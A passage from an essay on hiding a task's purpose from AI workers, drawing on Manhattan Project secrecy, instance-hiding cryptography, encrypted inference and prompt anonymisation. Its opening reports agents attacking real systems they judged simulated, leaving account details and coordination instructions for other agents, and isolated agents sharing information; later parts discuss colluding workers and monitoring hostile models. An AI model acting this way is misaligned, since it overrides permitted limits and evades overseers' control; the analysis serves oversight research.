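The overseers may have caused much of the error themselves. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt gave the models false information about their situation, and the models then had to weigh later evidence against it.

But false instructions can't be the whole explanation. The system prompt that Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce from AISI's test doesn't claim that the model is cut off from the internet, yet Mythos 5 decided that a real maintainer was simulated. The model supplied some of the false context itself by calling real people "personas" in its summary. It kept attacking even when the researchers replaced such words. Some context was also missing. Opus 4.7 had no list of permitted targets, so it guessed.

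Calling the task a competition may have been enough to suggest a simulation. Models can also get that idea during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that 0.76% of its internal traffic showed signs of a model thinking it was in a simulation.

An overseer who wants to hide the stakes can either not mention them or falsely tell the worker that nothing depends on its answer. The false statement is riskier, because a hostile worker may not believe it and a well-meaning one may take it as a reason to be careless.

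### Agents that share what they find

These agents had far more to read than a worker given a single fragment. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in one of them. The agents' mistakes therefore show how models judge stakes, but not how small an input would have to be to hide the stakes.

An input limit also depends on workers not sharing their fragments. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared information during another incident. In the drug-trial example, a worker that reads only "washout" puts the probability of a trial at 17%, and one that reads only "arm B" puts it at 5%. If they share their fragments, both can reach 91%.

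Agents can leave information for each other without a channel that the overseer provides. In one of AISI's runs, according to iTnews, a Mythos 5 agent left its account details in a public place for other agents taking the same test, and later added instructions for coordinating. Agents can also leave clues unintentionally. Anthropic found no attempts at coordination in its own four incidents, but Opus 4.7 came across user accounts on the real company's system with names like "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them. A model that already thought the company was part of the exercise could easily have taken such an account as confirmation.

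## Wartime workers who were not told what they were making

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed about 125,000 people, and most of them didn't know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, relied on *compartmentalisation*, under which supervisors told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone else. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) recounts that he kept even the British scientists working on it from getting a complete picture.

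Groves wanted to keep information inside the project, whereas an overseer who distrusts an AI worker wants to keep the worker itself from acting on it. Groves also had means other than withholding information from workers. Censors read letters, and some workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs, according to Oak Ridge Today (2018). Even so, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations.

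The main exception was Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Scientists there rebelled against the restrictions, and their director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings to exchange ideas. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, turned out to be a spy.

### Adjusting dials at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. Its 1,152 machines, called *calutrons*, sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field in a vacuum, where the lighter atoms followed a tighter curve and landed in a separate collector.

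The operators were mostly young women, many just out of high school. Moore's *The Calutron Girls* describes how an operator sat on a stool in front of a panel for eight hours, adjusting knobs and switches to keep a needle within a narrow range. One operator, Ruth Sisson Huddleston, recalled that she had no idea what they were doing and knew only that it would help win the war.

Some workers heard a false explanation instead. General Kenneth Nichols, who oversaw the plant, recalled a cover story that it was making a catalyst for petrol to let bombers fly further (American Nuclear Society, *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project*, 2025).

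Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the calutron, had his team start up each new unit and work out how to run it before the operators took over. Nichols noticed that the operators were producing more than the PhDs on Lawrence's team. Lawrence replied that the PhDs weren't trying, so Nichols told him to make them try, and the operators won the contest that followed. Neither Nichols nor Moore gives production figures, so the size of the operators' lead is unclear.

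Nichols believed the operators won because they "were trained like soldiers", while the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. The Department of Energy adds that the operators called a supervisor when something went wrong. On this account, the scientists lost because of their curiosity, and a physicist who had followed the instructions might have done just as well. The contest is therefore weak evidence that ignorance improves work, but it suggests that ignorance did little harm in this job, because the needle gave an operator all the information she needed.

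The operators knew who they were working for, that the work mattered to the war, and that the needle should stay in the middle. An enemy sympathiser among them could therefore have reduced production by letting the needle drift, even without having heard of uranium. Supervisors would have had to catch this by measuring each machine's output.

### Calculating at Los Alamos

Los Alamos split its calculations into even smaller pieces. In March 1944, the laboratory tested a procedure for simulating the bomb before the machines for it had arrived. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how each person in a room of desk calculators performed a single operation, such as adding or multiplying, and passed the result on by index card. Someone who only cubes numbers learns almost nothing about the purpose, like the worker in Ought's design who leaves the pointers closed.

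Leaving out labels had a similar effect. When a laboratory at Columbia University in New York took on some of the work, it posted its results to Los Alamos unlabelled, which made them meaningless to an outsider. The physicist Richard Feynman carried the labelled copy back.

Feynman later took over a group of technically trained soldiers who ran IBM punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what their numbers meant. *Los Alamos From Below* says that he got permission to give them a lecture on the project. After that, by his account, they worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. He says the group solved three problems in nine months before the lecture and nine in three months after it.

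Two historians of the laboratory give different figures. Lewis counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. In *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, Archer (2021) dates the lecture to around March 1945 and counts 12 problems from April to July.

| | Before the lecture | After the lecture | Increase in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
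| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Lewis (before) and Archer (after) | 8 problems in about 9 months | 12 problems in 4 months | 3.4 times |

Both accounts put the later rate at three problems a month, so they disagree only about how slowly the group worked before that. According to Lewis, the first problem took three months. If Feynman remembered that as the usual pace, it would explain his figure for the earlier rate.

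Other things changed besides the lecture. New machines that could divide, or multiply three numbers at once, had gone into use in November 1944. Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel as manager in January 1945. By Feynman's account, Frankel had stopped supervising anyone because he was too busy experimenting with the machines.

Archer attributes much of the increase to running up to three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each, so that machines no longer stood idle. That change alone could explain most of a threefold increase. However, Lewis says the soldiers came up with the idea after the lecture, so learning the purpose of their work may still have led to it. The people who calculated by hand never got such a lecture and might have served as a comparison, but neither historian tracks their output over time.

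The lecture gave the soldiers a reason to work hard and let them understand what their numbers meant. They now knew, for example, that a higher pressure meant a more powerful explosion. Shortly before the first test, they had to finish a single problem in about a month, and they found a way to correct mistakes without starting over. A mistake on one card affected only its neighbours at first and spread a little further with each cycle, so they recalculated only about ten cards around it. This small deck moved through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty and could catch up with it.

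Someone who only cubed numbers could not have found that shortcut, because finding it required understanding how the steps fitted together. The calutron operators had less to gain from that kind of understanding, since their instructions covered the whole job. How much ignorance reduces output seems to depend on whether the worker has anything left to work out.

### Uranium on both sides of a wall

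Feynman's other story is about safety at Oak Ridge. Staff there kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against the Army's wishes. He saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, which he recognised as uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said yes, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

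The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form, but it had not considered the effect of water. In a chain reaction, splitting atoms release particles called neutrons, which split other atoms. Water slows the neutrons, making them much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman estimated that in water a hundredth as much uranium could be enough for a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby.

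Oppenheimer sent Feynman, who found the plant even more dangerous than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed others just behind the wall in the next room. Neutrons pass through walls, so two sets of boxes that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A worker responsible for one room could have followed every rule about that room without knowing about the danger.

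A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes apart, without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were given the explanation. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. After the explanation, the staff set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

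Feynman claimed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention, but he told this story many years later and is its hero. The National Park Service confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. A contributor to an American Nuclear Society publication was confident that the designers of another plant there, K-25, had recognised the danger early and guarded against it as far as they knew how. So some people at Oak Ridge probably understood the hazard, even if those handling the liquid at the plant Segrè visited did not.

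### From spots on film to a nuclear explosion

In late 1945, small black spots began to appear on Kodak's X-ray film, between 10 and 100 on a typical sheet. The company's physicist Julian Webb traced them to the first atomic bomb test, as Physics Today's *Julian H. Webb*, an obituary from 1989, recounts. He got there in several steps:

1. The affected film had come in cardboard from one paper mill in Indiana, and the cardboard was radioactive.
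2. Radium was the obvious suspect. Before the war, Kodak had found that recycled cardboard could contain radium and had arranged for this mill to use carefully selected materials, as ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* explains. But the spots in the cardboard gave off beta radiation (fast electrons) and no alpha radiation (heavier particles). That ruled out radium and other natural sources.
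3. The radioactivity fell by half about every 30 days. At that rate, more than 99.9% of it disappears within a year, so the material had to be recent.
4. Chemical tests showed that it belonged to the rare earths, a group of similar metals. Together with the half-life and the energy of the radiation, this pointed to cerium-141, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split.
5. The mill had made a contaminated batch on 6 August 1945, three weeks after the bomb test in New Mexico, using water from the Wabash River. The most likely explanation was that wind had carried material from the test to Indiana, where it had got into the river.

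The bomb dropped on Hiroshima can't have been the source, because it exploded on the day the mill made that batch.

Webb's measurements were strong evidence only for someone who knew how to tell radioactive materials apart. To a worker who packed film, beta radiation without alpha radiation would have been as uninformative as the word "washout" is to someone who has never heard of a drug trial.

Webb also had much more reason to suspect an atomic bomb than most people would have had a year earlier. By then, everyone knew that such bombs existed, and he had spent part of the war working on uranium separation at Berkeley and Oak Ridge. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Julian H. Webb*, he worked at Y-12 for the Tennessee Eastman Corporation, which ran the plant. Woodlief Thomas, a physicist who joined Kodak in 1951, points out that this company was a Kodak subsidiary and that several of his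 own colleagues and bosses had started their Kodak careers at Oak Ridge. Webb may also have learned about neutrons from Feynman, since Oppenheimer had named Webb as one of the people who had to attend the safety briefing.

Another physicist, Chauncey Suits of General Electric, reached a similar conclusion with far less evidence. Time magazine reported that he had heard only that something radioactive was affecting Kodak's film when he guessed that it came from the atomic bombs exploded in New Mexico or Japan. Kodak replied that it had had some trouble with radium a while before, and the magazine judged Suits not quite right. It took Webb's measurements to tell whether the contamination came from the bombs or from radium.

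ORAU reports that Webb considered his finding so sensitive that he didn't publish it until 1949. But Time had already reported, within about a year of the test, that Kodak had traced the fallout.

### Which of them a pretrained model resembles

The operators and Webb each had only traces of a much larger project, but Webb inferred far more. Background knowledge explains part of the difference, but he also had better evidence. He could run experiments for weeks, while an operator had one needle to watch and risked her job by asking questions. Segrè's visit is a fairer comparison because he and the workers with the container looked at the same green liquid. Only he saw that a chain reaction was possible, though he already knew what the uranium was for.

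A pretrained model's background knowledge is much closer to Webb's or Segrè's than to the operators'. Its training data covers isotopes, neutrons and the Manhattan Project. Staff at Y-12 had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. That code name now appears in published histories, so a model that had learned it from them would recognize the subject. Groves worried about informed readers and wanted to keep news of the project out of publications read by anyone who knew enough science to guess what was going on, according to a passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025).

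A model's access to evidence may be closer to that of the operators. If it were given only a needle's position and the range it should stay in, it would learn no more about uranium than Huddleston did. But if a fault report mentioned the magnets, the vacuum and the two collectors, a reader who knows physics could recognise a machine for separating atoms by weight. Like Webb, a model with tools can also look for more evidence, but it may misinterpret what it finds, as Mythos 5 did.

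Wartime secrecy was also easier to keep because hardly anyone expected an atomic bomb. People can't assign a high probability to a purpose they have never thought of, whatever the clues. An overseer today has this advantage only if the model hasn't read about that kind of project. The model already has a reasonable prior for a drug trial or the defence of a computer network.

### Workers who cannot object

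Keeping workers ignorant of what their work is for can lower its quality, as with Christiano's translators, and it prevents them from objecting to the purpose. At Oak Ridge, it also put workers in danger.

When Robert Wilson, a colleague at Princeton, told Feynman about the plan to build a bomb, Feynman refused to take part and went back to his thesis. A few minutes later, he began to worry that Germany would build one first, and he changed his mind. Huddleston might also have taken her job if she had known its purpose, but nobody gave her that choice. She didn't find out what she had been working on until the day after the bombing of Hiroshima. Moore reports that she felt she had helped to end the war but couldn't stop thinking that she had also helped to kill the people who died in the bombing.

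An overseer with good intentions who hides a task's purpose loses a possible check on a bad plan, because workers can't object to a purpose they don't know. An overseer with bad intentions can hide the purpose to get help from a worker that would otherwise refuse. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which the attackers had given its model harmless-looking pieces of the work. A model that sees only such a piece can't tell whether someone is hiding the purpose as a safety measure or to keep the model from refusing.

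## Hiding the question with mathematics

Wartime secrecy worked best on people who knew no physics, but for some calculations an overseer can disguise a question so well that the worker learns nothing about it, however much the worker knows. Cryptographers call this *instance hiding*. Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1989), in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, described it as a game between two players, A (the overseer) and B (the worker). A wants to know f(x) but lacks the power to compute it, while B can compute f for any input. A disguises x as another input y, so that B can't work out x from y, then gets f(y) from B and uses it to work out f(x).

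### One worker and a random shift

Discrete logarithms are a convenient example. Arithmetic *modulo 23* keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 5² = 25 becomes 2. The powers of 5 from 5⁰ to 5²¹ give every number from 1 to 22 in a scrambled order, and then the sequence repeats. The *discrete logarithm* of a number is the exponent that turns 5 into that number. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, raising 5 to a power is still quick, but finding the exponent from the result is much harder, which is why encryption systems use discrete logarithms.

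Suppose an overseer wants the discrete logarithm of 11.

1. It picks a random number r from 0 to 21, in this case 7.
2. It multiplies 11 by 5⁷. Modulo 23, 5⁷ is 17, and 11 × 17 = 187 leaves a remainder of 3, so it sends the worker 3.
3. The worker finds that 5¹⁶ gives 3 and answers 16.
4. The overseer subtracts 7 and gets 9, which is correct because 5⁹ gives 11.

This works because multiplying a number by 5⁷ adds 7 to its logarithm. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the overseer adds 22.

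The worker saw only the number 3, which could have come from any of the 22 possible questions. It comes from 11 if r is 7, from 10 if r is 13, and from 3 itself if r is 0. Each question has exactly one such r, and every r is equally likely, so the worker had a 1 in 22 chance of receiving 3 whatever the question was. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between any two questions is therefore 1. The ratio for "washout" was 1 only for a worker that didn't know the word, but here it is 1 for every worker because it depends on the overseer's random choice, not on what the worker knows.

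The overseer must pick a new r for each question. If it disguised two questions with the same r, the worker's answers would differ by the same amount as the true logarithms.

The same disguise also makes tests impossible to recognise. An overseer can pick a random number s, send 5ˢ and check whether the worker answers s. Real questions and test questions are then both uniformly random numbers, so a hostile worker can't behave well only on the tests. (For discrete logarithms, the overseer doesn't even need tests, because it can check any answer by raising 5 to that power.)

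### The limit for a single worker

Many useful problems can't be disguised like this. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. One example is whether a school can fit all its classes into a week without clashes, since a finished timetable proves that it can. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick way to solve it would also give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Timetabling and many other planning problems are NP-hard.

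Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no overseer can hide everything but the size of an NP-hard problem's input from a single worker. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) specifies that the collapse would be at the third level. The theorem assumes that the overseer can use random numbers but has limited computing power, meaning that its computing time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The worker may be arbitrarily powerful.

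The logarithm example helps explain the theorem. A disguised question has to be equally likely to come from any input of the same size, so "What is the logarithm of 3?" could be a disguise for any of the 22 real questions. Anyone who knows that the answer is 16 can answer any of them by guessing the right r, and can check the guess with one multiplication. Similarly, if a scheme hid a yes-or-no problem behind a single message to a reliable worker, one stored answer for each input size plus the right guess would be a short proof of the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no".

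Nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of "no" for timetabling. An impossible timetable may have no simple flaw to point to. A perfect disguise would supply short proofs of "no" for every problem in NP. Fortnow and Szegedy's *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions* says that Yap showed in 1983 that this would make the hierarchy collapse.

The *polynomial hierarchy* is a ladder of problem types that resemble questions about a game. The first level contains questions like "Is there a move that wins immediately?" The second contains questions like "Is there a move that wins whatever the opponent replies?", and each further level adds another turn. A collapse to the third level would mean that all questions with more turns could be rewritten with three. Most researchers think this is false, but nobody has proved it. If every problem in NP were easy, the whole ladder would collapse,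 but then the overseer could solve those problems without a worker.

The theorem does not apply to discrete logarithms because the logarithm itself is a short proof or disproof of any claim about it. They are unusual in this respect. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* also proves, without assuming anything about the hierarchy, that for almost all yes-or-no functions, no scheme hides everything but the input's size from a single worker.

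### Several workers who can't compare notes

With more than one worker, an overseer can hide much more. Two are enough to hide the input x of a *linear* function f, such as a weighted sum. As *InstaHide* (2020) explains, the overseer asks one worker for f(x + r) and the other for f(r), where r is random, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get f(x). If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, neither worker learns anything about x.

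Multiplying two secret numbers takes three workers. Suppose the overseer wants the product of 2 and 3 modulo 5. It treats the two numbers as the point (2, 3) and picks a random direction, here (1, 4). It then gives the workers the points one, two and three steps away in that direction, one point each.

| Worker | Steps from (2, 3) | Point received | Answer modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | (3, 2) | 1 |
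| Second | 2 | (4, 1) | 4 |
| Third | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

After t steps, the product is (2 + t)(3 + 4t). This is a quadratic in t, and three values are enough to determine a quadratic. The overseer wants its value at t = 0, where the point is the real input. The standard formula for this is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third:

3 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 0 = −9, which is 1 modulo 5

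That is correct, since 2 × 3 = 6 also leaves 1. An overseer could do this multiplication itself, but the same procedure works for polynomials too long for it to evaluate.

No worker learns anything about the input from its own point. There are 25 possible inputs and 25 equally likely directions, and for each input exactly one direction takes the first worker to (3, 2). The direction (0, 0) has to be among the 25, or each worker could rule out its own point as the real input. This direction gives all the workers the real input, but they can't tell when this has happened.

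However, two workers who compare their points can recover the input. The first two would see that the line goes from (3, 2) to (4, 1), a step of (1, 4) modulo 5. One step back from (3, 2) gives the input, (2, 3). Even if they didn't know how many steps the overseer had taken to reach each point, they could narrow the 25 possible inputs to three. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents have shared information, so an overseer can't assume that workers will stay separate. It could guard against any two workers colluding by using a random curve instead of a line, but multiplying two numbers would then require five workers and a larger prime.

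Beaver and Feigenbaum proved in 1990 that this approach can hide the input to any *Boolean* function, which takes a string of bits and returns yes or no. Any such function of n bits can be written as a polynomial whose terms each multiply at most n bits. For example, "x or y" is x + y − xy. Along a random line, the function's polynomial becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 answers determine it. Fortnow and Szegedy report that Beaver, Feigenbaum and two colleagues later reduced the number of workers to n/(c log n), for any positive constant c.

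Fortnow and Szegedy also showed that a scheme with two workers, each answering one question with a single bit, has the same limit as a scheme with one worker: it can't hide an NP-hard problem unless the hierarchy collapses. They left open what two workers with longer answers could do.

*Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) gives positive results even for workers that collude before the protocol begins. This matters if the workers are copies of one model, because they share all their training and might settle on the same strategy without communicating. In the example above, a strategy agreed in advance wouldn't help them, because each copy still receives a random point.

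### What the worker still sees

Instance hiding conceals the input to a function but not the function itself, so the worker still knows what kind of task it has. If someone asks for discrete logarithms modulo a prime hundreds of digits long, the worker can guess that they want to break an encryption system. If a well-known program uses that prime, the worker can also guess which system. If the prime is 23, it can tell that no secret is at stake, because nobody would protect one with such a small prime.

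In the network-defence example, even perfectly disguising the log line would hide only details such as the server's name, because the question itself reveals the purpose.

The drug-trial fragment is more promising because its answer requires only a subtraction. An overseer could replace each date with a day number, disguise the numbers and ask for the difference. But most of the secrecy would come from leaving out "washout" and "arm B", just as Los Alamos kept people ignorant by giving them only numbers to add or multiply. The disguise would also protect the dates, which would be useful if a worker might recognise them, but subtracting the dates would take the overseer less effort than disguising them.

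### Why sentences are hard to disguise

These schemes rely on a fixed relationship between the answer to a disguised question and the answer to the real one. In the first example, multiplying the question by 5⁷ always adds 7 to the answer. Feigenbaum calls functions like this *random-self-reducible*, meaning that their value at any input can be worked out from their values at random inputs.

Ordinary language has no known relationship of this kind. If an overseer shifted each letter of "Is this log line suspicious?" by a random amount, the worker would receive gibberish, and the overseer would learn nothing about the log line from its answer. Changing a question about a hospital into one about a bakery would keep it readable, but the overseer couldn't work out the right answer for the hospital from the answer for the bakery. Some original questions would also be more likely than others to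 lead to the bakery question, so a knowledgeable worker could still infer something about the original.

In principle, Beaver and Feigenbaum's result covers language, because computers store text as bits. "When did the Spanish flu happen?" has 32 characters, or 256 bits at eight bits per character, so 257 workers could help compute each bit of the answer without learning the question. But each worker would receive 256 random numbers instead of a sentence and would have to evaluate a polynomial with up to 2²⁵⁶ terms. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the workers' computing power. A language model has learned to respond to text, which doesn't enable it to evaluate that polynomial at a random point.

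### Running a language model on encrypted text

Encryption avoids the limit for single workers because it offers a weaker guarantee. It hides the input only from someone who can't break the encryption, whereas the random shift hides it even from someone with unlimited computing power.

With *fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE), a computer can add or multiply encrypted numbers and get the encrypted sum or product. A user can therefore send an encrypted prompt to a server and keep the only key. The server runs a language model on the prompt without decrypting anything and returns an encrypted answer, which the user decrypts.

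This is slow partly because each encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, which takes a lot of computation. Language models also use operations such as division and exponentials, which the server has to approximate with polynomials. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed 5,890 refreshes for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to read a 128-token prompt. The model's encrypted parameters would have filled 112 terabytes, but the researchers compressed them to about one.

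On one Nvidia B200 graphics processor (GPU), the model took 241 seconds to read the prompt and produce its first token. Without encryption it took 0.02 seconds, so encryption made it about 12,000 times slower. Encryption slowed BERT-Base, a much smaller model, by a factor of about 5,700.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built THEMIS, an open-source system that packs the encrypted numbers together in a new way, making it 4.5 times faster than an earlier packing method on the same hardware. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, wrote software that plans how to divide the work among several GPUs. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, encrypted only the last 128 tokens of a long prompt and left the rest readable, for cases where only part of the prompt is sensitive.

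Producing a reply is a separate problem because a model generates it one token at a time. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sped this up by switching between two types of encryption, depending on the operation.

| Source | Model and hardware | Work done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one B200 | Reading 128 tokens | 241 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, eight B200s | Reading 128 tokens | 43 seconds |
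| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | Reading 128 tokens | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one RTX PRO 6000 | Reading 128 tokens | 85 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, eight RTX PRO 6000s | Reading 128 tokens | 22 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | Reading up to 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted | 85 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 4090s | Writing one token | 33 seconds |
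| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B, one A100 | Writing one token | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes |

At 33 seconds per token, a 100-word reply (about 130 tokens) would take over an hour. At 5.2 minutes per token, it would take about 11 hours. The internal research model that used 50,000 tokens to check whether its surroundings were real would have taken 19 days at the faster rate.

Some of these figures are uncertain. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. *ROSETTA*, which shares several authors with that paper, reimplemented the same method on an A100 and estimated 8 to 10 minutes. *ROSETTA* calculated its own figures by adding up timings for parts of the model.

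*Multi-party computation* instead splits the input into random-looking shares and distributes them among servers, which, like the workers in the multiplication example, must not pool them. Linear steps are fairly easy, but the other steps require the servers to exchange a lot of data. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way, using three servers and taking about five minutes per token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes for a similar system, BumbleBee, and reports that two earlier ones had to transmit about 60 and 285 gigabytes.

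These delays are getting shorter, and they may already be acceptable for work that isn't urgent. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest that a hospital could analyse genetic data this way, or a law firm could search a client's documents. Llama-3-8B is small by current standards, though, and larger models take longer.

### Hidden from the operator, not from the model

Encrypted inference hides the prompt from whoever runs the server, but it doesn't limit what the model can infer, because the model carries out its usual computation in encrypted form. If it would normally recognise a drug trial from "washout" and "arm B", it still will. Likewise, a model trained to give bad advice about hospital networks would still give it, and the user would see that advice after decrypting the reply.

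The researchers measure their success by how little encryption changes the model's output. You and colleagues found that the final internal values differed from the unencrypted ones by about 0.035%. In *ROSETTA*, the approximations needed for encryption raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 1.4%. The more closely the encrypted version matches the original, the more certain an overseer can be that the model still infers everything it would have from the readable text.

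The operator still has some clues, because it can see which model the user has chosen, how long the prompt is and how many tokens the model generates. Jayashankar and colleagues also note that FHE alone doesn't ensure that the server returns the right result. A hostile operator could therefore sabotage answers, but it couldn't choose which ones to sabotage based on what the prompts say.

If an overseer only wants to keep the operator from reading its prompts, it can use a processor that seals off part of its memory even from the machine's owner. This is much faster than hiding the prompts mathematically. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks that put the slowdown below 7%, but the user has to trust the hardware.

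Encryption can make it harder to catch a hostile model. A company that runs a model on readable text can check the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, or apply probes like those of Nguyen and colleagues to its activations. If the text is encrypted, the company sees only scrambled numbers, so the user, who has the key, would have to do the monitoring.

An overseer could hide the question from an AI worker by having it operate the server instead of answering the question. The worker would start the programs and move the encrypted files without being able to read them. But the worker would then be one of Dai's "human transistors", and the overseer would need some other program to answer the question.

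## Rewriting requests before a model sees them

An overseer has to give a language model text it can read, but can rewrite that text first. The usual method is to replace names with placeholders such as [PERSON_1], put distinctive phrasing into neutral language and drop details that the answer doesn't need. This takes little effort and works with any model, but in a large test on real prompts it did almost nothing to hide who had written them.

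### Linking anonymous prompts to their authors

Some services remove account details from their customers' prompts before passing them on to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The company that runs the model can then read the prompts but isn't told who wrote them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the company could identify the users anyway. The study used only what users had typed in over 175,000 conversations.

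| | General chats | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Median length | 45 words | 58 words |
| Known users re-identified at least once | Up to about 10% | About 50% to 75% |
| The same, by random guessing | Up to 1% | Up to 5% |

These conversations are much closer in length to a fragment than the texts that Desai and colleagues used.

The attacker knew which user had written each of the earlier conversations and tried to identify who had written the most recent quarter of the data. It compared conversations by *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. In the simplest attack, it found the old conversation whose embedding was closest to the new one's and guessed that the same person had written both. In one case, this linked two conversations held five months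 apart, with more than 40,000 candidates to choose from.

Some of the new conversations came from people with no earlier record, and the attacker should have left those unattributed. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of these people who had at least one conversation wrongly attributed to a known user. The figures in the table are for a rate of 10%. Only about 30 of the known coding users appeared in the later data, so 50% to 75% of them is roughly 15 to 23 people. The figure for general chats is based on 500 to 1,500 users.

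### What placeholders leave in place

Pham and colleagues then applied two rewriting tools to the prompts. One, StyleRemix, put every message into formal language and the active voice. The other, a "scrubber" from a service called OpenAnonymity, used a language model to replace the names of people, organisations, places and projects with placeholders. It also removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitalisation. Neither tool meaningfully reduced the attacker's success.

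This may be because the scrubber's instructions require it to preserve the user's intent, the requested output, the main technical constraints and the structure of the text, since changing these would make the answer worse. If a programmer keeps working on the same unusual kind of software and always pastes in an error message before asking for a test, the rewritten requests will still show both patterns. Pham and colleagues didn't measure how much topic, structure and working habits each contribute, but concluded that changing only the surface style doesn't work against embeddings.

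Placeholders conceal a request's purpose even less well than they conceal a person's identity. In one of the scrubber's built-in examples, it replaces a patient's name, date of birth and record number but leaves the request for a summary "for morning rounds". A reader who can't identify the patient can still easily tell that the request comes from a hospital. Another example, a question about two ways of sending data over unreliable mobile connections, goes through unchanged because it contains nothing to replace.

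The scrubber had less to remove than it would in ordinary use, because the creators of both data sets had already filtered out personal details. Pham and colleagues had also deleted file paths, web addresses, usernames and the names of software projects from the coding conversations. The attack therefore worked without names even before the scrubber ran.

The measure is also strict, because linking one conversation is enough to re-identify a user. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of linking each conversation, and rewriting halves this to 5%. If a user has twenty conversations and the chances are independent, the probability of linking at least one falls only from 88% to 64%. An overseer who sends out many fragments has the same problem.

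More drastic changes did not help much either. One method replaced every word with a random choice from a model's predictions. This made the coding conversations unintelligible, but the attacker still re-identified about 40% to 50% of the users. Another method left the prompts unchanged and added a message intended to make the embedding model represent the conversation as being about something else. It had little effect on re-identification.

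A judging model rated how much of the users' requests each change preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scrubber scored about 4.8, StyleRemix scored 4.5 on coding conversations and 4.2 on general chats, and randomly replacing words scored 1.6. The scrubber keeps requests largely intact but does little to protect the user.

Rewriting can work better if it targets the clues an attacker relies on. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an AI agent decide whether a particular journalist had written a news article, given up to 500 of that journalist's earlier articles. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the agent scored 0.83 on the original articles and 0.76 on plain paraphrases, a modest drop similar to some that Desai and colleagues found. When the agent listed the clues it had used and a model rewrote the article to remove them, the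 score fell to 0.56. But the same agent both listed the clues and judged the rewritten articles, and a different attacker might use clues that the rewrite left in.

### A worker without past records

A worker that sees a single fragment has no labelled collection of earlier prompts to compare it with. When Zhang and Zhang's agent had a stored collection of articles for comparison, its first three guesses included the right author for 15.6% of articles, but without one it could not name any article's author, even though it could search the web.

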